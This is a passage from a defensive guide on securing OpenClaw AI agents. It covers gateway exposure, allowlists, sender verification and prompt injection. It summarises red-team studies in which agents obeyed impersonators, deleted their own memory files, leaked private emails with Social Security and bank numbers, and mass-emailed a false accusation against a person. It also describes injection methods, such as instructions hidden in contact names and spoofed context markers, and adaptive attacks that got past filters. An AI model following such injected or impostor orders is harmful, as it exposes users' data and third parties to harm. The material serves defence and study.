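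These tokens controlled Moltbook accounts but did not open the operators' mailboxes or gateways. They endangered the operators less directly, because a person who took over a popular account could put text in front of many other agents at once. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the site was "a live demo of everything security researchers have warned about". An operator who lets an agent join such a service should give it a dedicated account and a token that works nowhere else.

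### Closing the interface and checking it

The safest setting, which OpenClaw calls "loopback", makes the gateway accept connections only from its own machine. SecurityScorecard said in February that the exposure happened because the program listened on every network connection by default, but loopback is the default in the code of O'Reilly's patch from two weeks earlier. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* now lists loopback as the default on an ordinary computer, and all network connections as the default when the program detects that it is running in a container. Operators who use containers should therefore set loopback explicitly or check exactly which ports the container software publishes.

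Docker, the most common container software, sends traffic for published ports along a different route through the computer's firewall, so a rule that blocks a port on the host may have no effect on the container, even though the firewall appears to be on. OpenClaw's manual explains where to put the rule so that it covers container traffic, and warns that IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, needs its own matching rule.

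The operator should require authentication even for local connections. OpenClaw's setup now generates a token by default, and the gateway won't start on a wider network without a valid token, password or trusted login service. It also rejects blank passwords and the placeholder values from its published examples. The built-in security audit warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. Length matters because the gateway slows down wrong guesses from its own machine but never locks the client out.

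According to the manual, anyone who holds this token has the operator's full rights over the gateway, even if they request narrower permissions with it. An operator should not lend it to a colleague who only wants to look at one conversation.

For remote access, OpenClaw recommends Tailscale Serve, which connects a user's devices through a private network and leaves the gateway on loopback. SecurityScorecard suggests similar tools, including WireGuard and Cloudflare Tunnel. A tunnel avoids opening a port to the internet, but some tunnels also act as proxies that connect to the gateway over loopback. GitLab's advisory on the BlueBubbles fault lists Tailscale Serve, Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok among these, so people who followed the usual advice could have been exposed to that fault. They still needed authentication and current software.

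Operators who keep an ordinary reverse proxy have to list its address in `trustedProxies`. They should also configure the proxy to overwrite any forwarding header that a visitor sends, because the visitor can supply a false address if the proxy only adds to the header. Current versions of OpenClaw reject requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine when the gateway uses a token or password, so failing to list the proxy now usually produces an error message.

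The operator then needs to test the result from outside, since the control page should open on the gateway's own machine either way. The manual recommends scanning every port on the machine's public address, and the scan should run from a different network. Only ports that the operator opened deliberately should respond, usually those for remote login and the proxy. If the gateway's usual port, 18789, also responds, something is wrong. The test is worth repeating after each major update or change of router or server.

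A closed port does not stop every attack on the interface. The one-click vulnerability worked even against gateways on loopback, because the operator's browser could reach them from the same machine. According to MITRE, a malicious page used the browser to connect to the local gateway, change the agent's configuration and turn off confirmation requests. It could then run commands on the host machine. The attack took milliseconds after the click. The remedy is to install updates promptly, and operators should also avoid visiting unfamiliar sites in the browser they use to control the agent.

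If the outside test finds an open interface, the operator has to do more than close it. SecurityScorecard advises replacing every key on the machine, since any of them may be compromised. The operator also has to remove any chat sessions an intruder may have copied, because these can keep working after the port is closed.

### Giving the agent its own account

All of these measures can fail, so it makes sense to limit what an intruder would gain. The simplest way is to give the agent its own accounts. For WhatsApp, OpenClaw recommends a two-phone setup in which the agent has its own number and the operator messages it from a personal one. The manual gives similar advice for Signal and Telegram, to keep personal conversations private.

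If the assistant has its own number, an intruder who takes over the gateway can write only as the assistant. The brother would see a request for money from the family's agent, in a thread that contains only the agent's earlier messages. He might still believe it, particularly if the agent had been reliable, but he would have more reason to ring and ask. The intruder would also not have years of personal messages to read or imitate. WhatsApp may restrict accounts that connect through unofficial software, and if it blocked the assistant's account, the operator would keep their personal number. Nous Research, which makes an agent named Hermes, recommends a dedicated number for this reason.

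The same applies at work. Auth0, which sells login services, advises against putting a personal agent in a group chat and recommends a separate, deliberately limited work bot instead. In the example company, customers would receive mail from an address that clearly belongs to the assistant, and an intruder could not use that address to write as the managing director.

A separate account is less convenient. The agent can no longer answer a friend in the operator's name or search old personal chats, which are jobs people install it to do. Operators can recover some of this by forwarding individual messages to the agent. For mail, they can have the agent save drafts for them to send, but an intruder who controls the agent can still read the personal mailbox if the agent has access to it. An operator who decides that the agent must use a personal account should at least tell close contacts, and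 agree with them to confirm any request for money or a password by phone.

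## Checking who is giving the agent orders

An attacker does not need to get into the gateway if the agent follows orders that arrive as ordinary messages. Whether the agent should act on a request depends on which account sent it, who controls that account, and whether that person may order the action. Suppose the brother in the iPad example writes again and asks for the password to the family mailbox. The message comes from his usual account and he is the one typing, but he has no right to the password.

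Separate checks are needed for which account sent a message, who is typing, and whether that person may order the action. Messaging services give every account an identifier, so a program can compare the sender's identifier with a list and get the same answer every time. A program cannot see who is typing, but a question sent to another device can give some evidence. The operator decides who may order an action, and the software can enforce that decision only if it is in the settings. Without any of these checks, the language model has to judge all three from the text in its context.

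### Twenty researchers against six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) recorded what can happen when models make these judgements. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents and invited lab members and other collaborators to try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

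Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer at a cloud host, so that it could not damage the researchers' computers. It had an email account and shared a Discord server with its operator, other researchers and other agents. It could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. OpenClaw gave the model the operator's identity, but the model could not reliably verify that a message came from that person.

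One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its operator, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, belonged to the person it had just refused.

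The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, including the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity, and began preparing to shut down the system when the researcher asked. The researcher then got it to delete the files that held its memory, persona, tool settings and records of people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

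The researcher used the same account throughout. In the first channel, the model could compare the account's ID with earlier messages, but the second channel had none. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the operator's user ID in the agent's instructions, which would give the model something to compare in every channel. The model would still have to make the comparison each time, and a persuasive message might lead it to skip it. The gateway's code can make the same comparison without reading the rest of the message.

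After the two weeks, a researcher used this kind of impersonation again. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that an invented man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She told it to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and some other people. Only an unrelated account suspension stopped it from posting on Moltbook. Within minutes, several study participants had contacted the researcher to ask about the message.

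If the man had been real, the damage to his reputation would have been hard to undo. He would have had no dealings with the agent and no chance to check who had given it the order. The recipients would have had little reason to doubt the email, since it really came from Ash's account.

### Orders from people who used their own names

Many requests succeeded without a false identity. One researcher, who was not their operator, asked the agents Doug and Mira to list directories, create and transfer files, and show what files contained. They did most of this, even when a request had no clear purpose and did not benefit their operator. Doug refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its operator, Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in doing so.

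Ash disclosed much more to a researcher who was discussing lost emails with it. The researcher rejected its suggestions and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then said time was running out and asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records, each with a sender's address, subject line and internal ID, and most of them had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the emails, Ash also supplied nine unrelated ones in full.

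In another test, Shapira and colleagues gave Jarvis a fictional operator named Danny and put private details in his mailbox, including a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical information. Jarvis refused when an outsider asked directly for the Social Security number. But the outsider claimed to be working on an urgent project with Danny and asked for a list of the emails from a 12-hour period, then for their text and a summary of each. Jarvis sent them without removing the Social Security number or the bank account number. The first list was incomplete, but Jarvis returned all 18 conversations when the outsider asked it to check.

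Jarvis seems to have responded to how the request was worded. It treated "the Social Security number" as a secret, but not the email containing it. Teaching the model to recognise more kinds of secret would help only with requests that resembled those kinds. A restriction that stopped the outsider from reading Danny's mailbox would have blocked both requests, whatever their wording.

Shapira and colleagues found that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. Written instructions do not reliably prevent this. In a later test by the security company Varonis, reported by The Hacker News, an agent sent credentials to someone posing as a colleague, even though its instructions required it to verify senders first.

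### How far the results apply

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these failures exist, which takes only one success, and did not estimate how often they occur. They also did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's operator before one found a method that worked. An operator therefore cannot use the study to calculate the chance that a given message will fool an agent, or to rank Kimi K2.5 against Claude Opus 4.6.

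The agents resisted a fair number of attacks. One refused to pass disguised instructions on to other agents, and another would not forge the sender of an email. Jarvis, after handing over Danny's mail, refused to alter a bank account number in the stored messages, although the outsider argued at length for the change. These refusals are encouraging but were inconsistent. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, yet when a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

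The setup was also more open than OpenClaw recommends. OpenClaw's manual is written for people who trust one another, but these twenty had been invited to break things, and a short list of permitted senders would have kept most of them out. This objection is strongest for a personal agent that only needs to accept messages from a few people. The example company's assistant has to answer customers, so it must accept messages from strangers.

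### Five allowlists that matched names

With an allowlist, the model doesn't decide who may write to the agent. But an allowlist is only as reliable as the information it compares, and OpenClaw's code sometimes repeated Ash's mistake. The Hacker News describes an analysis, published by InfoSec Write-ups, that turned OpenClaw's past security advisories into rules for searching its code. The search found five more flaws, in the extensions for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. In each case, the startup code looked up people on the allowlist by display name instead of by a stable ID.

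VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains why such a flaw is easy to miss. An extension may check account IDs correctly while it is running, but still get the wrong IDs when it starts. Suppose an operator puts "Anna Berg" on the allowlist for a company's Slack:

1. Another person with an account in that workspace changes their display name to "Anna Berg".
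2. The gateway restarts, perhaps for a routine update, and searches the workspace for that name.
3. It finds the other person's account and puts that account's ID on the list of permitted senders.
4. When that person writes to the agent, the gateway compares the IDs, finds a match and lets the message through.

An operator who checked only the configuration would still see Anna's name. The real Anna might lose access, which could be the first sign of a problem, or both accounts might work.

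The severity ratings vary more than the flaws do. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, rates the Discord flaw 8.6 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) and *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) give the same score for Slack and Zalo. OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) rates the Teams flaw only 2.3, on the assumption that the attack needs particular conditions and does limited damage. These scores cannot reflect what a particular agent holds. If the example assistant took orders through Teams, an impostor there could reach the customer database and the cloud key.

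OpenClaw fixed the Slack and Zalo flaws in version 2026.5.3, the Discord flaw in 2026.5.7 and the Teams flaw in 2026.5.12. According to the security company Corgea, version 2026.5.7 fixes the Matrix flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) also describes. Version 2026.5.12 and later should therefore include all five fixes.

OpenClaw had made this kind of mistake before. VPNCentral notes that it had fixed a Telegram flaw by requiring numeric sender IDs, but each extension handled its own allowlist, so the fix didn't protect the others. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes an earlier Matrix flaw, in which OpenClaw could match the local name in a sender's ID without checking the server name. A Matrix ID contains both, much like an email address, so someone with the name "anna" on their own server could pass as the company's "anna".

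A name check can also treat two different names as the same. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, and GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) reports that this could turn two distinct names into the same text. An outsider could then pass the check without copying the permitted name exactly.

A change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, made stable IDs the default. Operators who still want to match names on Teams have to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The documentation in the same change describes setup software that converts names to IDs. The operator should check whose ID the software found, because if it found the wrong person's, every later comparison will use the wrong ID.

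### Checking the account before the model runs

The operator should enter stable IDs on the allowlist directly. These are the numeric sender ID for Telegram, the user ID for Slack and Discord, the full ID including the server for Matrix, and the object ID in Microsoft's company directory for Teams. The safest approach is to get the ID from the person's profile or an administrator, then confirm with the person that it is theirs. Someone who only searches for a name can choose the wrong account, just as the software did.

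Updating OpenClaw may leave old entries in the configuration, so the operator should replace any names, handles or email aliases still there. VPNCentral also recommends checking the logs for unfamiliar account IDs attached to trusted names. If one turns up, the operator should remove it and find out what that account asked the agent to do.

The gateway should make the comparison before it assembles the model's context. A message from an account that is not on the list then never reaches the model, however urgent or friendly it sounds. This would have stopped the false Chris in the private channel if the researcher's own account was not on the list. In a shared workspace, where the researcher might have legitimate access, the gateway would also need a rule that only Chris's ID may order a shutdown.

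Email needs a stricter rule, and the simplest is to accept no orders by email at all. A sender can choose any display name and can sometimes forge the address too. Mail services can check that a message came from the domain in its address, but a message from a new domain that resembles the company's can pass that check. The agent can still read a customer's question and draft an answer, but the gateway should not give an email the operator's authority based on the sender's name.

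An account check shows only which account sent the message. If someone has stolen the operator's phone or copied a logged-in session, the ID is still correct, so the message passes.

### Pairing new senders

When a new person writes to the agent, OpenClaw uses short approval codes, a process it calls pairing. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the gateway does not process the person's message before the operator approves the code, so the sender cannot use the message to persuade the agent to let them in.

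Guessing a code is impractical because an eight-character code from a 29-character alphabet has 29⁸, or about 500 billion, possible values (Huang, 2026, *OpenClaw Threat Model*). A stranger is more likely to succeed by persuading the operator to approve a code, for example by using a colleague's name and photograph. The operator should ring that colleague on a known number and ask them to read out the code on their screen. If it matches the code in the request, the colleague is using the account that asked for access.

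Operators can also turn pairing off and let anyone send direct messages. In OpenClaw this requires both an "open" policy and an asterisk in the list of permitted senders. If the policy is "open" but the list contains only particular accounts, the gateway admits only those accounts. A reviewer should therefore check every channel's list for an asterisk.

Pairing does not limit what a person may do after approval, so a customer approved to ask one question could also use the agent to reach the private mailbox or the customer database. The operator can give such people a separate agent, on its own gateway, that has no access to either.

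OpenClaw's strict example configuration also keeps a separate conversation for each sender on each channel, which helps keep one person's messages out of the context of another's. But as Ash's case shows, a refusal or suspicion in one conversation may not carry over to the next. An operator who decides to block someone therefore has to do it in the gateway's settings, where the block applies to every conversation.

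### Separate rules for group chats

Someone the operator trusts in direct messages may not need to command the agent in a group. Groups also contain people the operator has never approved. Each group should therefore have its own list of people who may trigger the agent, and the operator should check that permission for direct messages does not carry over to groups.

GitLab describes a past flaw in OpenClaw's iMessage channel that let approval for direct messages also satisfy the check for groups. If the operator had approved a plumber to arrange a visit, the plumber could have given the agent orders in any group the agent served that included both the plumber and the operator.

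Blank settings can also let in unauthorized senders. GitLab (2026) reports that OpenClaw's Teams extension, before version 2026.3.8, could treat an empty list of group senders as permission for everyone, though an operator might reasonably have thought it admitted nobody. The only reliable way to check that a setting keeps people out is to send a harmless request from an account that should not have access and confirm that the gateway ignores it. The operator should repeat this test in each group and after any change to the channel's settings.

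OpenClaw's strict configuration also requires people in WhatsApp groups to mention the agent before it responds. This reduces the number of messages that start a run, but it does not authenticate the sender, because anyone in the group can mention the agent.

Even when the list of allowed senders is correct, thread history can bring in messages from people who aren't on it. GCVE's *GHSA-8pf2-vj79-4wxg* (2026) describes a Teams flaw in which OpenClaw fetched messages that the sender list should have filtered out. Version 2026.3.31 fixed the flaw.

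### Deciding what each person may order

Once the gateway has identified which account sent a message, it can apply rules for that account. The example company's managing director might start with a table like this one.

| Sender | What the agent may do at once | What needs the director's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director | Search mail and files, look up customers, arrange meetings | Delete records, write to the whole customer list |
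| Colleague on the Slack list | Look up a customer, arrange meetings | Share a file outside the company |
| Customer writing by email | Answer from published information, suggest a meeting time | Disclose any record about that customer |

The managing director has to turn each row of the table into settings that control which tools and data the agent can use for that sender, because copying the table into the agent's instructions would not enforce it. If the software can't apply different settings to different senders within one agent, the company needs separate agents for customers and staff.

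These rules also help when an agent has correctly identified someone, because people often have permission for one task and not for another. An agent that has only a record that someone is "trusted" cannot determine which tasks that person may request. The outsider who got Danny's emails had given no proof that Danny had approved the project, but even proof that he worked with Danny would not have entitled him to the whole mailbox.

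Rules for each sender have drawbacks. If they are too narrow, the agent will refuse useful work and people will ask the operator to widen them. They will also miss some harmful combinations of requests. For example, a colleague might collect the full customer list by looking up customers one at a time, without ever making a request that needed confirmation.

### Confirming grave actions on a second channel

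The operator should confirm an order outside the conversation in which it arrived if the action could do serious damage, such as deleting data, writing to many people at once, sharing a credential or changing the list of permitted senders. Huang also recommends confirmation outside the original channel, because some messaging services let people forge or imitate a sender's identity.

The software should pause the action and send an approval request to an address the operator chose in advance. It must not use a phone number or link from the message itself, because an impostor could have supplied it. If the order came through Discord, the request might go to an approval app on the operator's phone that uses a different login. The request should show the action, the recipients and the content the agent intends to send. In the false emergency, the real Chris would have seen a request to email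 Ash's whole contact list and could have refused it.

The software also has to wait for the answer before it acts. If the model decides which actions are serious enough to confirm, a persuasive message may cause it to skip confirmation by claiming there is no time. The operator should instead build the confirmation requirement into the tool, so that the mail tool, for example, cannot send to more than a set number of people without approval.

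A second channel is most useful when someone has stolen the operator's account and so passes the account check. If the agent asks for confirmation through the same account, the thief can approve the request.

Two agents in the study, Doug and Mira, verified their operator's identity by asking an account that they had been told was compromised. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their operator Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email. To make sure, they asked Andy's Discord account, and Andy replied that he was still himself. The agents treated this as proof, although an impostor in control of the account could have written the same thing. Each also took the other's agreement as support, even though both were relying on that one account.

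The researcher offered to prove his identity with a photograph and by answering questions. Doug pointed out that a sender who chose the method of proof could decide what counted as proof. That was sensible, but the same reasoning would have locked out the real Andy if he had lost his accounts. The operator therefore needs to arrange a way to regain control in advance, such as a second device with its own login or physical access to the gateway's machine, where the operator can stop the program without having to convince the model.

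The two channels also have to be independent, so that compromising one doesn't compromise the other. If the operator's email account can reset the passwords for both Discord and the approval app, someone who steals the email account may get both. Two apps on one unlocked phone offer little protection against a person holding that phone. An intruder who already controls the gateway may be able to skip the confirmation step or forge its result, so the services that hold the most valuable data should have their own confirmations outside the gateway.

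Operators can also approve requests they have not fully seen. Corgea lists an OpenClaw flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10, in which the approval display cut off long text and could hide the command the operator was approving. Even a complete display may not help if operators get so many requests that they approve them out of habit, so it makes sense to require confirmation for only a few actions.

An operator can confirm an action that the agent had no good reason to propose. For example, an operator who is expecting an invoice may approve a payment to the wrong account because an email gave the agent false bank details. Many other actions are too minor to need confirmation. When the operator asks for a summary of the day's mail, the order comes from the right person and is within their authority, but one of the emails may contain instructions to the agent.

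## Instructions hidden in messages and shared content

An outsider's instruction can reach the model even if the operator has closed the gateway and accepts orders only from allowlisted accounts. Suppose a supplier sends the operator a contact card on WhatsApp, and the operator forwards it to the agent and asks what the company does. The message passes the sender check because the operator sent it, but the supplier wrote the name on the card, and any instruction in that name enters the model's context with the operator's request. Web pages that the agent fetches do not go through a sender check.

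### How a contact's name became an order

In June 2026 the security company Imperva showed that an outsider could use this gap to run a program on an OpenClaw user's machine. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes attacks through shared contacts, shared locations and vCards (standard files for contact details).

A messaging app handles shared contacts, vCards and locations as records with separate fields, such as a name and a phone number. The gateway has to turn each record into text for the model. For a contact, OpenClaw wrote the name and number in a short label in angle brackets and put it directly into the text of the operator's message. The Hacker News explains that OpenClaw wrapped fetched web pages in a marker that identified them as untrusted, but did not do this for contacts, vCards or locations.

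The contact's name therefore appeared among the operator's own words. The angle brackets made this worse. A name can contain them too, so an attacker could write one that seemed to end the label early. The model then had no reliable way to tell the rest of the name from the operator's request.

The operator would probably not notice the attack, because the apps showed only the first part of a long name. The name was the only contact field that always reached the model, so the attack had to go there. In a vCard it went in the full-name field, and in a location it went in the label used for the place's name.

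Imperva ran the tests with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hidden text contained instructions to download a program from the researchers' server and run it, and the agent followed them with all three kinds of item. The program only created an empty file, but a real attacker's program could have done anything the agent's account allowed. Imperva did not report how many attempts it made, so the attack's success rate in these tests is unknown.

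OpenClaw's developers fixed the fault in version 2026.4.23, before Imperva published its findings. The software now puts contact names, vCard fields and location labels in a separate metadata block marked as untrusted. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants and notes that no standard governs how software should present such items to a model. Someone evaluating another assistant can share a contact with it and check where the name appears in the session transcript.

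OpenClaw had made a similar mistake before. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*, versions up to 2026.2.2 could include a Slack channel's topic and description in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. Anyone who could edit the topic could therefore add text to the system prompt.

In these cases the software put an outsider's text in the wrong place, which developers can fix once they know about it. It is much harder to stop a model from following an outsider's instruction that is in the right place and correctly labeled.

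### Attempts that failed

In Imperva's first attack, the researchers hid an instruction in an image, in a colour close to the colours around it, but Gemini did not follow it. They think developers have trained models to resist image attacks because people have reported them many times, while an instruction in a contact's name was unfamiliar. That is plausible, but the name also arrived as text inside the operator's message and the image did not, so the instruction's position may have mattered as much as the attack's novelty.

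Shapira and colleagues also recorded several failed injections in case 12 of their study of OpenClaw agents. A researcher asked an agent to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook. The announcement contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false story about deleted data. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them. It also refused when the researcher uploaded a picture of similar instructions pinned to a corkboard.

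The researcher then typed fake configuration commands and tags that claimed administrator authority. The agent answered that "fake authority tags don't grant authority", and it responded consistently to more than 14 variations. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it was responding to what the requests meant rather than how they looked.

These refusals are weak evidence about the contact card. The researcher made the requests openly rather than hiding them in material that the operator had asked the agent to process. Some were also for things that models usually refuse anyway, such as how to start a car without its key. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a failed attempt does not mean the attack can't happen.

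### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have three main ways to help a model resist injected instructions. They can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less authority, or use a filter to detect attacks. Many published tests of these defences used a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers can study a defence and adjust their attacks based on what happens when they try them.

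Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against this kind of adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 under adaptive attack.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

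Some of the 12 defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the limits set by the model's developer. The others were against prompt injection and covered all three approaches.

### Marking untrusted text

OpenClaw's label for web pages is an example of marking. Another is spotlighting, which separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model how to treat each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it.

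Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each method. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Some successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so reminding the model of that task does not help much against them.

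An attacker can also imitate the markers. MITRE describes a February 2026 demonstration in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that misused the markers OpenClaw uses to structure the context. The model called a tool that ran the researchers' script, which added instructions to the agent's future system prompts.

Marking is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops some simple attacks. It also makes transcripts easier to review, since the operator can see which text came from outside.

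### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to follow instructions from some sources and ignore them from others. They give it tasks in which the data contains a planted instruction, and adjust the model until it completes the user's task and ignores the planted instruction. The aim is for the operator's request to take priority over anything in an email or a web page.

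Nasr and colleagues tested two defences of this kind, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Against StruQ, the attack succeeded in every case they tried. Many of the successful attacks imitated system-level instructions. A model that has learned to prioritise system instructions still has to work out from the text which ones are genuine.

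Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a study by the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, which found that training a model on more attacks does not solve prompt injection. The researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

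At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy with the larger collection on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11. The sample is small, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think one reason is that an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it works, so thousands of successes may be rewordings of a few ideas.

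The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Large developers are automating the same process. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that OpenAI can fix them before wide release. OpenAI says its latest models had already reached top scores on commonly used robustness tests, which makes those tests much less useful for finding remaining weaknesses.

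### Detection filters

A detection filter is usually a smaller, separate model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. It is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

Nasr and colleagues got more than 90% of their attacks past the filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% past a fourth, PIGuard. Their program could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. People in the competition also found 123 attacks that worked under the strictest setting. Many of these attacks looked like routine business text, such as a company policy that required the agent to delete a file. A filter strict enough to catch such text will also flag a lot of genuine mail.

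Blocking text can keep an agent from finishing its task, even when the filter is right to flag it. PromptGuard discards a flagged document entirely, including any information the agent needed from it. In the Waterloo study, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. An outsider could exploit this by adding suspicious text to a document to stop the agent from reading it.

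Other detectors look at the agent's behaviour. MELON, for example, runs the task twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the material. If the agent calls the same tool both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the material. Nasr and colleagues' search still succeeded against MELON 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when they assumed the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the attacker could then write instructions that took effect only on the first run.

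Filters have even less to detect in agent phishing, where an impostor makes a believable request and the agent carries it out without checking who sent it. The agent that Varonis tricked into sending credentials received what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, with no hidden text.

The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and many tries, and they warn that the success rates for different defences are not directly comparable. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A 95% success rate in this study means that a determined attacker with good access will probably find a way through, not that 95 of the next 100 hostile emails will succeed.

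### What the 2026 tests measured

Newer models resist injections much better than those of a year ago. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports an early test of OpenClaw in which 91% of injections succeeded when the agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The developer who ran the test scored that setup 2 out of 100 for security, compared with 39 for one running Claude Opus 4.5, so the choice of model already mattered.

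Anthropic published more detailed results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that reports the company's tests of the model. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Type of work | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
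|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Controlling a computer | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Using a browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The safeguard in the first two rows was a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a second check that can block a dangerous tool call, so an attack has to get past both.

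The previous model, Opus 4.8, did far worse without safeguards, with attackers succeeding on 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browser attempts. A good result in one type of work also does not guarantee a good result in another. Against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, attackers succeeded on only 0.45% of coding attempts but on 29.7% of browser attempts.

Anthropic gave the attackers some advantages that real ones usually lack, such as practice on the same scenarios. But the coding attacker had practised against earlier models, and might have done better if it had practised on Opus 5. The probes may not be included when someone connects OpenClaw directly to Opus 5, because Anthropic describes them as part of its products. The columns without safeguards are therefore the safer guide for that setup.

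Anthropic also compared models from several companies on a benchmark it built with the security company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their companies' public services, which may have had some. The attacks were fixed, so the comparison is open to Nasr and colleagues' criticism of such tests.

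Gray Swan later published its own results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, generally did worse. Operators might choose such a model to keep private mail on their own machines, but it could make the agent much easier to hijack.

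Test results also depend heavily on who is testing. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that system, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. The attack used a web page that did not tell the model to do anything harmful, but the agent's ordinary steps in handling the page led it to run his code.

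PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a model closely related to Gemini 4 Argon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, while developers have an interest in reporting low attack success rates. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers and found differences that make quick comparisons unreliable. A success rate is therefore of little use without the type of work, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

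### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a *p* = 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 200 attacks succeeds is about 63%. Sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Here *n* is the number of attacks, not the total number of emails that arrive.

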